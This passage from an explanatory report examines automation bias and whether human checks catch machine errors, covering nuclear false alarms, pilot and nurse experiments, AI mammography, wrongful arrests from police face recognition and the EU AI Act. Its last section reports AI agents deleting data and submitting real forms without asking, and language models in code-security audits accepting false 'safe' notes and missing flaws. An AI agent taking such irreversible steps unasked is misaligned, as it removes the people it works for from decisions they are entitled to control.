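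Petrov's judgment therefore mattered more than that of any one officer in the American cases. If he had reported the attack as real, his superiors would have had to consider it at a tense time, less than a month after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner. But he could not launch missiles himself, and the commanders above him could still have waited for radar confirmation. Accounts of that night depend heavily on what he and a retired general recalled years later. He stopped a false warning from gaining support, but nobody can show that he alone prevented a nuclear war.

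### How much the near-misses prove

None of the three alarms led to a launch, but that is weak evidence about the risk from the next one. Even if each alarm had a 63% chance of leading to a launch, there would be a 5% chance that none of the three did.

There were many lesser alarms. In a 1980 report to the Senate, Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater counted 147 occasions in 18 months when US officers had to evaluate a possible missile threat. None led to a launch. If these alarms were independent and equally dangerous, that record would rule out a risk of mistaken launch above about 2% per alarm, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate of alarms, a 2% risk would mean about two mistaken launches a year. The true risk must have been far lower, since decades have passed without one, but most alarms were probably easier to dismiss than those of 1979 and 1980.

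The alarms also occurred when officers had little reason to expect an attack at that moment, even in the tense autumn of 1983. In a war or severe crisis, they might think an attack much more likely before any alarm sounded. They might then treat a single warning as enough and dismiss a radar's failure to detect anything, perhaps by assuming the enemy had jammed it.

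## Does telling people to verify, or adding a second person, reduce errors?

Accident reports rarely show how much one safeguard contributed, because every crew was supposed to follow the same rules. Experimenters can measure this by giving a safeguard to some people and not to others. They have tested reminders, second crew members, training, warnings and rules about who judges first, and several of these helped less than one might expect.

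### Pairs, prompts and three kinds of training

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested three remedies in one experiment, which Skitka described in the report to NASA. They gave 144 students the same tracking task, gauges and map as in their earlier experiment, with a similar unreliable aid. Forty-eight students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, the pilot did the tracking and pressed all the buttons. The copilot helped watch for events while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real copilot's other duties.

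The experimenters told one group of students that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and told a second group that they must check them. They gave a third group the same instruction as the second, and also explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

On average, students missed 1.85 of the six events the aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions (commission errors). Neither a second person nor the "Verify" prompt significantly affected either kind of error. Training affected only commission errors.

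| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Could check | 3.84 |
| Must check | 3.31 |
| Must check, with the two errors explained | 2.59 |

The group that learned about the errors did significantly better than both other groups, though it still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The smaller difference between the "could" and "must" groups may be due to chance.

In this experiment, training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Both the NASA report, which has the detailed results, and the journal article, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000), report this, so a 1998 abstract that differs on which kind of error fell is probably wrong. The result makes sense because a wrong instruction from the aid can prompt people to remember their training, but nothing prompts them when the aid misses an event.

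The experiment was large enough to show that the partners were not acting as independent checks. Students followed about 54% of the wrong instructions, or 3.2 out of six. If partners had made errors independently at that rate, and either could have stopped the other, pairs would have followed only about 29%, or 1.8 out of six. With 48 pairs and 48 individuals, the experimenters would almost certainly have noticed a difference that large. They could have missed a benefit smaller than about 0.75 errors, so a second person may have helped a little.

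The "Verify" prompt appeared with every instruction, right or wrong, so it didn't indicate which ones to doubt. An alert that appears only when two sources disagree, like the one the FAA required on the 737 MAX, gives the pilot a reason to doubt at least one of them.

NASA's Ames center ran a parallel simulation with professional airline crews, and Skitka reports that automation bias remained a problem there too. No pilots flew alone for comparison, so the simulation could not measure how much the second pilot added. *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports that neither the training nor the prompts had any effect on the crews. It's not clear why the training helped students but not professionals. Airline pilots already learn to cross-check their instruments, so it may have taught them little.

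### Why a second person may add so little

Partners at one screen share most of their information. In the student experiment, both saw the aid's instruction at the same moment, so the copilot always knew the aid's answer when judging the gauges. The copilot also had to do arithmetic, and had to speak up in time to stop the pilot from pressing a button.

People may also try less hard when they share a job. Psychologists call this social loafing, and it is much like the shirking that Sagan feared among guards. Skitka cites work by Harkins and Szymanski in which people had to spot brief flashes on a screen, and those in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as those working alone. Other research suggests that an audience can improve performance, so it wasn't obvious beforehand which effect would be stronger.

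Dietlind Cymek tested directly for loafing in two experiments, reported in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). Participants did several tasks at once, including cross-checking an automated system. Some worked alone, and others shared the checking with a partner. Those who shared it and expected only the team to be evaluated made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer of the system's failures. Even when Cymek combined both partners' findings, the teams did no better than one person alone.

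Loafing may not be the only reason that teams find no more failures than people working alone. Suppose a person working alone finds 80% of failures, and each partner in a team of two finds only 60%. If the partners miss failures independently, together they would find 84%. If the team finds no more than 80%, the partners must be missing the same failures more often than chance would predict, perhaps because some failures are harder to see.

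Participants who expected feedback on their own performance checked about as well as people working alone, and their teams found more failures than individuals did. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* describes a similar experiment, in which people cross-checked less and missed more of the unexpected failures when told that a crewmate was monitoring in parallel. Telling them that each person's performance would be tracked and reported reduced the effect.

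These results seem to conflict with Mosier and colleagues' finding that making pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. But those pilots had no partner to share the blame, and individual feedback may work mainly by removing the excuse that somebody else was watching.

The same effect can occur when the partner is a robot. Cymek later studied people who inspected circuit boards after a robot had. According to the journalist Susan Pinker's *Does Working With Robots Make Humans Slack Off?*, those working with the robot found about 20% fewer defects. People in the experiment with hidden life-support readings had a similar problem when they opened the right readings without taking them in.

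### Double checks of medicines and mammograms

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. The check is independent if the second nurse works out the drug and dose without hearing the first nurse's answer. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. Where the rules required a double check, only about 1% of doses received an independent one. For more than 90%, the first nurse had shared information that could influence the second.

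For those medicines, doses that two nurses checked were not significantly less likely to involve an error than doses that one nurse checked. This suggests that a hospital can follow a double-checking rule very consistently and still get little benefit from it. There were too few independent checks to assess whether those reduce errors. A second nurse who hears the first nurse's answer before checking is in the same position as the F-15 wingman over Iraq, who heard "Hinds" before he looked.

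Breast screening offers a better test of independence. In many European programs, two radiologists read every mammogram, and some programs hide the first radiologist's opinion from the second. *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading* (Klompenhouwer, Voogd and colleagues, 2015) compared the two methods in the southern Netherlands. When the second reader did not know the first reader's opinion, screening found a larger share of the cancers but also recalled more healthy women for further tests.

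Effort may explain part of the difference. Cymek told Pinker that radiologists who know that someone has already checked an image "slack off." Hiding the first radiologist's opinion may not solve this, because the second can still know that a first reading took place. But it does prevent the second radiologist from adopting the first one's answer.

AI can also be one of the readers. In *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023), two radiologists and an AI read the mammograms of more than 55,000 women. One radiologist and the AI together found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for the two radiologists. A program whose mistakes differ from a radiologist's can therefore be as useful a second reader as another radiologist, at least in screening.

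The larger MASAI trial, also in Sweden, instead used AI to sort mammograms by risk, so that most went to one radiologist and the riskiest went to two. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Khaberni's *الذكاء الاصطناعي في الطب* (2026) gives the results for more than 105,000 women.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |

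The radiologists' reading workload fell by about 44%, with no important increase in false positives. The share of cancers that screening missed fell by about a quarter, from 26.2% to 19.5%.

This is strong evidence for the whole arrangement, but it does not show that the radiologists were good at catching the AI's mistakes. They could see its marks, so their readings were not independent of it. An accurate AI can improve the average result even if radiologists accept most of its errors, as Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists did. Screening also leaves time to correct a false alarm, since a recalled woman has further tests before anyone operates.

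### Letting people see the aid fail

A more direct approach is to show people the aid's failures during training. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. One group's training included faults for which the aid raised no alarm. The experimenters told the other group only that such failures might happen.

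The people who had experienced the missing alarms monitored the process more carefully and made fewer omission errors. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully and made no fewer commission errors.

In Manzey's later experiment, students who had seen the aid make a wrong diagnosis were less likely to accept another one. People seem to learn to distrust only the function they have seen fail. If so, an air defense crew that has practiced with missiles the classifier missed may still accept a false "missile" label, and needs to practice with false labels too. However, the 24 participants are too few to rule out a small effect on commission errors.

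Training people on real failures has limits when a system rarely fails. Instructors would have to simulate the failures, and they can only simulate the kinds they have thought of. Patriot crews, for example, had no drill for a friendly aircraft that looked like a missile.

### Do warnings work?

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested several warnings on people who classified pictures of tissue from imaginary patients by whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI gave advice on 60 pictures and repeatedly made the same kind of mistake. Participants then classified 25 more pictures without the AI.

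In the first experiment, with 175 people, one group read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, another read that it was right 80% of the time, and a third received no figure. The two figures mean the same thing, but emphasizing the errors did more to stop people from following wrong advice. It also made them less likely to repeat the AI's mistake when they later worked alone. In the second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning that AI can be mistaken or biased also made people less likely to repeat the mistake later.

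The third experiment, with 243 people, compared the warned participants with others who had no AI. The warning gave some protection, but people with the AI still made more errors than people without the AI. It made no significant difference whether the AI's mistakes were false alarms or misses.

Because of this carryover, a checker can repeat the machine's error without seeing its answer for the current case. Suppose a clinic asks a doctor to diagnose each patient before looking at the AI's answer. If the doctor has spent months using an AI that calls a certain harmless pattern a disease, the doctor may have learned to make the same mistake. A checker who has never used the system would be better, though often less practical.

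The older experiments do not contradict these results, because Skitka and Manzey warned every participant who used an aid and so had no unwarned group for comparison. Their warnings may have prevented some errors, but many remained. It is also unclear how much the wording of a warning matters. Vicente and Matute cite Kim and Song, who found that telling people an AI's accuracy made them less willing to accept its advice, but that it made no difference whether they gave the figure as 80% right or 20% wrong.

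Warnings work best where people can do the task without help. Vicente and Matute chose errors that participants could see, and in their earlier work people had classified such pictures well on their own. People who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones can respond to a warning only by rejecting more answers of both kinds. If the AI is right 95% of the time, they would reject about 19 right answers for every wrong one.

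Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. That is true if "prevent" means "eliminate". Training about errors, experience of failures and warnings have each reduced the bias in some experiments, but errors remained in all of them.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

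Cognitive forcing means making people think before they can accept an answer. The idea came from medicine, as a way to interrupt hasty diagnoses. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*, an experiment with 199 people who had to replace an ingredient in a meal to lower its carbohydrates. In the three versions they tried, people had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it to appear, or click to ask for it.

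Cognitive forcing reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation. The researchers pooled the three versions for their main comparison, so the result does not show that deciding first works by itself. People gave the lowest ratings to the versions that reduced overreliance the most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. An organization that adopts such a design should expect complaints, and perhaps attempts to get around it.

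Vicente and Matute describe mixed results from giving people explanations so that they can look for flaws in the AI's reasoning. Some researchers found that explanations increase overreliance. Vicente and Matute also cite a 2024 meta-analysis in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, is less encouraging about cognitive forcing. According to Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose accuracy the researchers lowered in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%. In the last block, the researchers also mismatched what the physicians heard with what they saw.

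The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. They evidently rejected many of the wrong answers, or their accuracy would have fallen much further. But few realized that the machine had deteriorated. Only six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned it without prompting, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly.

One group of physicians judged each sound before seeing the AI's answer. Judging first did not improve their performance, and in the last block they scored 52%, compared with 65% for the physicians who saw the AI's answer first.

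This result does not show that judging first is harmful. The overall score of 58% is about midway between the groups' scores of 52% and 65%, which suggests that the groups were about equal in size. If each had 24 physicians, and individual scores typically varied by 25 percentage points around the average, the margin of error on the 13-point gap would be about 14 points, so the gap could be due to chance. Under the same assumptions, though, a large benefit from judging first would be unlikely.

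There are several possible reasons why making a first judgment did not help. A first judgment adds useful evidence only if the person can make a good one, and the mismatched sound and display may have misled physicians before they saw any advice. People may also readily abandon a weak guess when a usually reliable machine gives a different answer. And when the AI makes the same mistake as the person, the agreement can make the person more confident in it, as happened in Röthlingshöfer's experiment.

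Neely notes that 38% of the physicians were still in training, that the task involved a single skill, and that real systems usually fail less abruptly. The researchers call their results initial evidence. But a radar fault can be just as abrupt, and the Gettysburg's operators also had to recognize that a familiar source of information had stopped working.

### What recorded first judgments can reveal

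Even if judging first does not help the person who does it, the recorded answers can help an organization to notice a failing machine. Suppose a physician is right 75% of the time without help, each case has two possible answers, and the physician's errors are independent of the AI's. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (AI accuracy × 0.75) + (AI error rate × 0.25)

| AI accuracy | Cases in which the first judgment agrees with the AI |
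|---|---|
| 90% | 70% |
| 60% | 55% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 0% | 25% |

If the AI's accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, a physician who sees ten patients might agree with it on five or six instead of seven, and would have no reason to think that unusual. A hospital with 1,000 recorded cases would see about 550 agreements instead of 700, a drop far too large to be due to chance. If physicians record only a final answer, after the AI has influenced it, the records will not show much of that drop.

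The researchers who ran the heart-sound trial suggest monitoring of this kind across whole organizations. It suits hospitals and banks, which make thousands of similar decisions and can correct many of them. It is less useful to a ship's crew that may fire at only one aircraft in a deployment, unless many crews pool their records from exercises.

### What separates the remedies that worked

The remedies that failed mostly asked people to do what they already knew they should do. The "Verify" prompt and the instruction that students must check added no information, and people still saw the aid's answer first. A second person at the same screen, or a second nurse who has already heard the dose, adds little new evidence and may not add much attention either.

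The more successful remedies showed people the machine's faults, had them judge without knowing a colleague's opinion, or led them to expect that their own misses would be noticed. Students followed fewer wrong instructions once they understood the error, and they monitored better after the machine had failed to give an alarm. People working in pairs stopped loafing when they expected separate results for each person. Pairs of radiologists found more cancers when neither knew the other's opinion.

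These conditions don't guarantee success. Training about errors did not help the professional crews, and the physicians who judged heart sounds first did no better. An organization therefore has to test a safeguard on its own staff and equipment. Neely proposes planting known errors among the cases that people review and measuring how many they catch. Airport security services already similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of passengers' bags.

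Such a test needs many planted errors. A reviewer who catches all of 20 could still have a miss rate of about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 5% at the same confidence level would require catching 59 in a row. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, including cases in which the classifier reports high confidence and the contrary evidence is easy to overlook. If they appear much more often than real errors do, reviewers will expect them and look harder than usual, so the test will overstate how well the safeguard works.

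## Does a confirmation rule protect people whom police AI misidentifies?

Police departments that use face recognition usually tell officers to find other evidence before arresting anyone it identifies. US police have still wrongfully arrested at least 16 people because of face recognition matches. Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research group at New York University's law school, gave that count in September 2026, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. In many of these cases, officers made a second check, but it relied on the suspect's appearance, as the software had.

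### How a search produces a suspect

A search starts with a "probe" image, often a still from a security camera. The software turns the face into numbers, compares them with the numbers for each photo in a database, and gives each photo a similarity score. It returns the closest photos as a ranked list, and a person decides whether any of them shows the suspect.

In a Detroit shoplifting case, a Michigan State Police examiner chose the ninth of the 243 images on the list, according to *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026). The image showed Robert Williams, who was innocent. The paper also cites an experiment in which professional face examiners made more false matches and found fewer true ones when their lists were longer.

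A large database is likely to contain people who look alike. Florida police share a system with about 15 million mugshots and 25 million driver's license photos, according to The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026). If one unrelated photo in a million scored above the cutoff, a search of all 40 million would return about 40 innocent lookalikes. The culprit might also be among the results, but if the database has no photo of him, every match is wrong.

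This is why police policies call a match a lead. Under the Florida system's terms of use, a result does not by itself amount to probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest.

### What investigators skipped

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (January 2025) examined records from 23 police departments and found that 15 had arrested people without independent evidence linking them to the crime. Most of these arrests broke the departments' own rules. The Post also identified eight wrongful arrests. Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025) includes a tally of what went wrong in them.

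| Police failure | Cases, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Did not check an alibi | 6 |
| Did not collect key evidence | 5 |
| Ignored the suspect's physical characteristics | 3 |
| Ignored contradictory evidence | 2 |

Most of these failures look like weak automation bias, in which people do not consult the contrary evidence, but some are harder to classify. Police in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks although DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else. The Post implies that the police disregarded this evidence, but Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, write that the police did not wait for the forensic results.

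In at least five of seven wrongful arrests that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) reviewed in 2024, police had received explicit warnings that a match was not probable cause, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification*.

Yu and Wessler, who work for the ACLU, list 14 wrongful arrests. They count only mistaken matches, so they leave out Jason Vernau, one of the Post's eight, whom the software identified correctly. Vernau had cashed a legitimate check at a Miami bank on the day of a fraud there, and a bank investigator sent police the wrong video clip. In 2025, Jacksonville police arrested a man whose photos someone else had sent to an undercover officer. The face match was correct, but the man had nothing to do with the messages. In both cases, a second person comparing the faces would have confirmed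 the match. Bank records in Vernau's case, or data from the online account in the Jacksonville case, could have shown that police had the wrong man.

Nobody can calculate an error rate from these counts. Few departments keep records of their searches, and the Post found that only seven states explicitly required police to disclose them. Innocent people who pleaded guilty, or who never learned that police had used the software, would not be on any of the lists.

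### The arrest of Christopher Gatlin

In December 2020, two men beat a security guard, Michael Feldman, on a train platform near St. Louis. Feldman suffered a brain injury and told police he remembered almost nothing. Months later, Detective Matthew Shute used software to compare a still from a video with more than 250,000 mugshots. The software's manual called for high-quality images, but the video was blurry, and a hood and surgical mask hid much of the attacker's face. The software returned several names, and Shute pursued Christopher Gatlin, a 29-year-old father of four with no apparent link to the station.

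In August 2021, officers showed Feldman photos of six men. According to the Post's description of body-camera footage, he put Gatlin's photo in the discard pile and pointed to another man, saying, "I want to say it's him." The detectives did not immediately accept his answer. Feldman then brought Gatlin's photo back and said he was unsure. A second detective encouraged him to picture the two men in stocking caps. When Feldman chose Gatlin, the detective said "Okay!" and told him to sign the photo.

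Police had no other evidence when they filed their complaint, in which they wrote only that Gatlin "has been identified". He could not pay the $75,000 bond and spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. He believed he was at home during the attack, but police first approached him eight months later, when he could no longer prove it.

The footage emerged only after an officer mentioned it in a deposition. In February 2024, a judge watched it and excluded the identification. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next month. Shute agreed in court that his steps were not a reliable way to identify a suspect.

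The lineup was a real check in that Feldman could reject Gatlin, and at first he did. But the detectives kept going until he gave the answer they expected.

### Why a lookalike passes a lineup

Even a perfectly run lineup would have been weak evidence against Gatlin. The software had picked him because he resembled the man in the video, so an honest witness might well pick him for the same reason. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness errors, told the Post that police may effectively "trick" a witness this way. ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) calls this a "rigged lineup". Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven wrongful arrests to such lineups.

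Suppose a witness picks the real culprit from six photos 60% of the time. If the suspect is innocent and looks no more like the culprit than the other five do, a witness who picks someone 60% of the time will pick him in about 10% of lineups, so the likelihood ratio is 6. But if software has found an innocent man who closely resembles the culprit, the witness might pick him 50% of the time, and the ratio falls to 1.2. If the chance that police have the right man is 25% before the lineup, an identification raises it to 67% in the first case and 29% in the second.

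The problem is smaller when police find a suspect through a fingerprint or a phone record, because a mistake in either would not usually lead them to someone who looks like the culprit. The order in which police gather the evidence therefore matters less than whether both pieces depend on the suspect's resemblance to the culprit.

In Williams's case, the person who viewed the lineup had seen the theft only on surveillance video, according to BridgeDetroit. The lineup added even less independent evidence, because the software had searched with an image from the same footage.

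A detective's own comparison of the photos can also fail to catch a misidentification. In 2025, police in Fargo, North Dakota, obtained a warrant for Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, after a facial recognition match in a bank fraud case. Tom's Hardware reports that a detective compared the suspect with Lipps's driver's license and social media photos, relying on her features, build and hair. Her bank records later showed she had been in Tennessee at the time. By then she had spent more than five months in jail, though Fargo police say a probation violation may explain some of that time.

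Fargo's police chief said investigators had taken additional steps "independent of AI". A person's comparison of photos is independent of AI in that sense, but a resemblance between two people can mislead both the person and the software. Police in neighboring West Fargo, who had run the search, said they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone in their own fraud case, although the same match led to an arrest in Fargo's (Sottile, 2026, *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman for crimes*).

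### Detroit's rules on lineups and warrants

From 2019, Detroit had a rule against arrests based solely on a facial recognition match, but police still arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking in February 2023. They had put her photo in a lineup after the match. If a lineup counts as other evidence, officers can follow such a rule and still arrest a lookalike.

The city closed that gap in June 2024, when it settled Williams's lawsuit. The agreement, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), sets these conditions:

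- **The search.** Police may search only with still images, and only in cases of serious violent crime or first-degree home invasion. Two examiners and a supervisor must approve any lead.
- **The report.** Examiners must record flaws in the probe image and how many other photos of the candidate are in the database. If the software returned one photo of a man but missed four others, that is a reason for doubt.
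- **The lineup.** A supervisor must first confirm that independent, reliable evidence links the suspect to the crime. The witness must have seen the culprit in person. An officer who does not know which photo shows the suspect presents the photos one at a time.
- **The arrest.** A match plus a lineup identification is not enough. Police need additional independent evidence, and two commanders must approve the arrest or warrant request in writing.

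The settlement also bans face recognition images from lineups. That alone would do little, since a different photo of the same lookalike could mislead a witness just as easily. Requiring other evidence before the lineup protects people better, because most innocent lookalikes would never appear in one.

Detroit police searched far less often after the change.

| Year | Face recognition searches |
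|---|---|
| 2020 | 115 |
| 2023 | About 100 |
| 2024 | 28 |
| 2025 | 9 |

The figures come from BridgeDetroit, except the 2023 number, which is calculated from the 91% fall BridgeDetroit reports. About 60% of the searches in 2020 produced a possible match, but only one of the nine in 2025 produced a lead. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026) lists no searches that broke the policy in 2025 up to December 21. The department attributes the decline to the new rules.

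The ACLU's list has no Detroit arrest later than Woodruff's, but this is weak evidence that the evidence rule itself works. Even if 1 search in 100 led to a wrongful arrest, the expected number from the 37 searches in 2024 and 2025 would be less than one. So far, the settlement may have protected people mainly by discouraging searches, which is still a benefit but could also leave some crimes unsolved. The department told BridgeDetroit that it had no data on how many searches led to arrests or convictions. It had completed the audit of past cases that the settlement required, but did not immediately supply the findings.

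The rules also depend on someone enforcing them. A federal court can enforce Detroit's until June 2028, but individuals have less certain protection. In 2025, a judge dismissed Woodruff's lawsuit against a Detroit officer despite calling her arrest and detention troubling, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025).

### Choosing who compares the faces

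A department can improve the first human check by choosing reviewers who are good at telling faces apart. David Dobolyi of the University of Colorado Boulder and colleagues gave nearly 4,000 people a standard face recognition test and compared human judgments of similarity with those of six face recognition systems. People varied widely in ability, and those who scored highest agreed most with the algorithms (*Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?*, CU Boulder Today, 2026). Dobolyi said the average person may be worse than a given system, and that organizations should measure their reviewers' ability as they measure the software's.

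The result supports testing reviewers before assigning them to check matches. It doesn't show that the best scorers would catch the most false matches, because agreeing with an algorithm about similarity is different from noticing when it is wrong. A skilled reviewer may see the same strong resemblance between two strangers that the software found, and so make the same error for the same reason. A department should therefore test reviewers on pairs of similar-looking strangers that its own system has wrongly matched.

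The choice of system matters too. Dobolyi's team found that agreement between people and software sometimes differed for Black and white faces, and that the pattern varied by system. According to *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), reviewers' success depends on the algorithm and its security configuration. This may be partly because a stricter cutoff removes the false matches that are easy to spot and leaves reviewers with the closest lookalikes.

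Even a perfect reviewer can establish only that two photos show the same person. Vernau really was the man in the bank's video.

### The alert that was already cancelled

Checking an alert doesn't protect a misidentified person if the response continues after the check finds the error. On October 20, 2025, an AI system that searches camera footage for guns sent an alert about Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student who had been holding a bag of chips outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The school district's safety staff reviewed the alert, found no weapon, and cancelled it, but the response continued.

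The principal did not realize this and reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for support. Officers arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed Allen and searched him before finding that he was unarmed.

The human reviewers checked the evidence, as a confirmation rule requires, and rejected the label. But the original alert had also reached the principal, who could start a police response without the reviewers' approval. The district could have prevented this by sending alerts to the principal only after review, or by having the police dispatcher check the alert's status before sending officers.

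Holding back every alert for review would be dangerous if a gunman were really there, since a delay of even a minute or two could lead to deaths. During the review, a school could lock its doors or send officers to wait nearby, which are both easier to reverse than an armed confrontation. A cancellation has to reach everyone who received the alert.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in policing, hiring and education. Under Article 14(4)(b), the people overseeing such a system must be able to remain aware of the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias.

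Article 14(5) adds a rule for remote biometric identification, which includes identifying an unknown person by comparing their face with a database. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A government could therefore exempt the police, even though their mistakes can put people in jail.

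The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. Anyone relying on either rule will need to check the amended text for the date in force.

Separate review matters because experiments on two-person checks found little benefit when partners shared the same information. But two people working separately can still be misled by the same resemblance. Under Article 14(5), they must confirm the identification, while Detroit requires evidence that the person committed the crime. The European rule might have protected Williams if two able reviewers had rejected the match, but it would not have helped Vernau.

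Another provision, Article 26(10), bars police from making a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a search of recorded images. The provision resembles Detroit's 2019 rule, and police could evade its purpose in the same way, by adding a lineup.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that the awareness requirement will achieve much by itself. It applies explicitly to providers, the companies that develop the systems, but deployers, the organizations that use them, control many causes of automation bias. A police department, for example, decides how many cases an officer handles and how much time each one gets. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers have a duty too, because Article 26 requires them to give overseers the necessary training and support.

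Enforcement would also be difficult. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single bad decision is rarely enough to prove automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine the conditions of the review or look for time stamps that suggest nobody paid attention. They reject the idea that a provider could comply by adding a notice that automation bias exists, since Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They want the Act's technical standards to refer to current research on what reduces the bias.

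They also point to the opposite risk, that providers could encourage overseers to reject too many correct outputs, leaving deployers and the people affected to bear the harm. In a face search, rejecting a true match may let a culprit go free, but police can still find him by other means.

### Do oversight rules make flawed tools acceptable?

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. He argues that the policies do harm because they let governments adopt flawed tools by promising that a person will catch the mistakes. When that person misses a mistake, officials can blame them instead of the decision to use the tool.

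The "lead only" warnings fit Green's argument because they let departments present face recognition as safe while officers made arrests based on a match. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, similarly warns that oversight can become "procedural theater" when the work leaves people no realistic chance to question the system.

The case for keeping such rules is that police would probably go on using the software without them. Michigan State Police say a ban would force examiners to compare images manually, making investigations slower and more expensive. Defense lawyers can also cite a written rule, and courts can enforce it. Detroit's settlement of a lawsuit over one arrest now requires police to give prosecutors the search forms whenever they file charges, which can help defense lawyers find out that police used the software. The ACLU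 supports these rules for departments that insist on using the technology, but its lawyer Ramis Wadood told BridgeDetroit that the number of searches should be zero.

Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green wants it to show that using the algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight, and then to obtain public approval. He does not propose removing people from decisions. Detroit meets part of Green's standard, because a civilian board must approve changes to its policy and receives weekly reports on searches. To meet the rest, the department would have to publish its audit and show how often the required evidence clears a person whom the software and the examiners had picked.

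## Do AI agents check before they take an irreversible step?

An AI agent can act on a label without waiting for a person. It may delete a file labeled unused or pay an invoice labeled due. In tests, language models like those behind such agents often accept a reassuring report from another program without checking it. Agents have also deleted data and submitted real forms without asking, and when they do ask, people approve almost every request.

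### How models respond to "safe" and "vulnerable" notes

Static-analysis tools examine a program's code without running it. Some companies pass the findings to a language model, which decides whether the code has a security flaw. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested what happens when the findings are wrong. They collected 916 pairs of functions (short pieces of a program), each with one version that had a known flaw and one that was repaired. They ran 16,572 audits with eleven model configurations from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI.

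With some flawed functions, the model received a false "safe" note, which said the code contained a protective check when it did not. With some repaired functions, it received a false "vulnerable" note, which said the newly added check was missing. The model could disprove either note by reading the function. Liu and Gao compared the results with those for true notes about the same parts of the code.

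| Model | Flaws found, true notes | Flaws found, false "safe" notes | Repaired code cleared, true notes | Repaired code cleared, false "vulnerable" notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
| deepseek-flash | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
| qwen-plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

False "safe" notes made two of these models miss more flaws, though the result for deepseek-v4-pro is based on only 29 functions. The other two labeled most functions vulnerable regardless of the notes, so the notes could change few of their verdicts. False "vulnerable" notes did not mislead any of the four models, and two of them labeled significantly more of the repaired code safe.

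Liu and Gao then correctly predicted that seven more models would show the same imbalance. On average, false "safe" notes moved these models' verdicts 11 percentage points towards "safe", while false "vulnerable" notes moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable". After a false "safe" note, four of the seven found significantly fewer flaws, with drops of 13 to 19 points.

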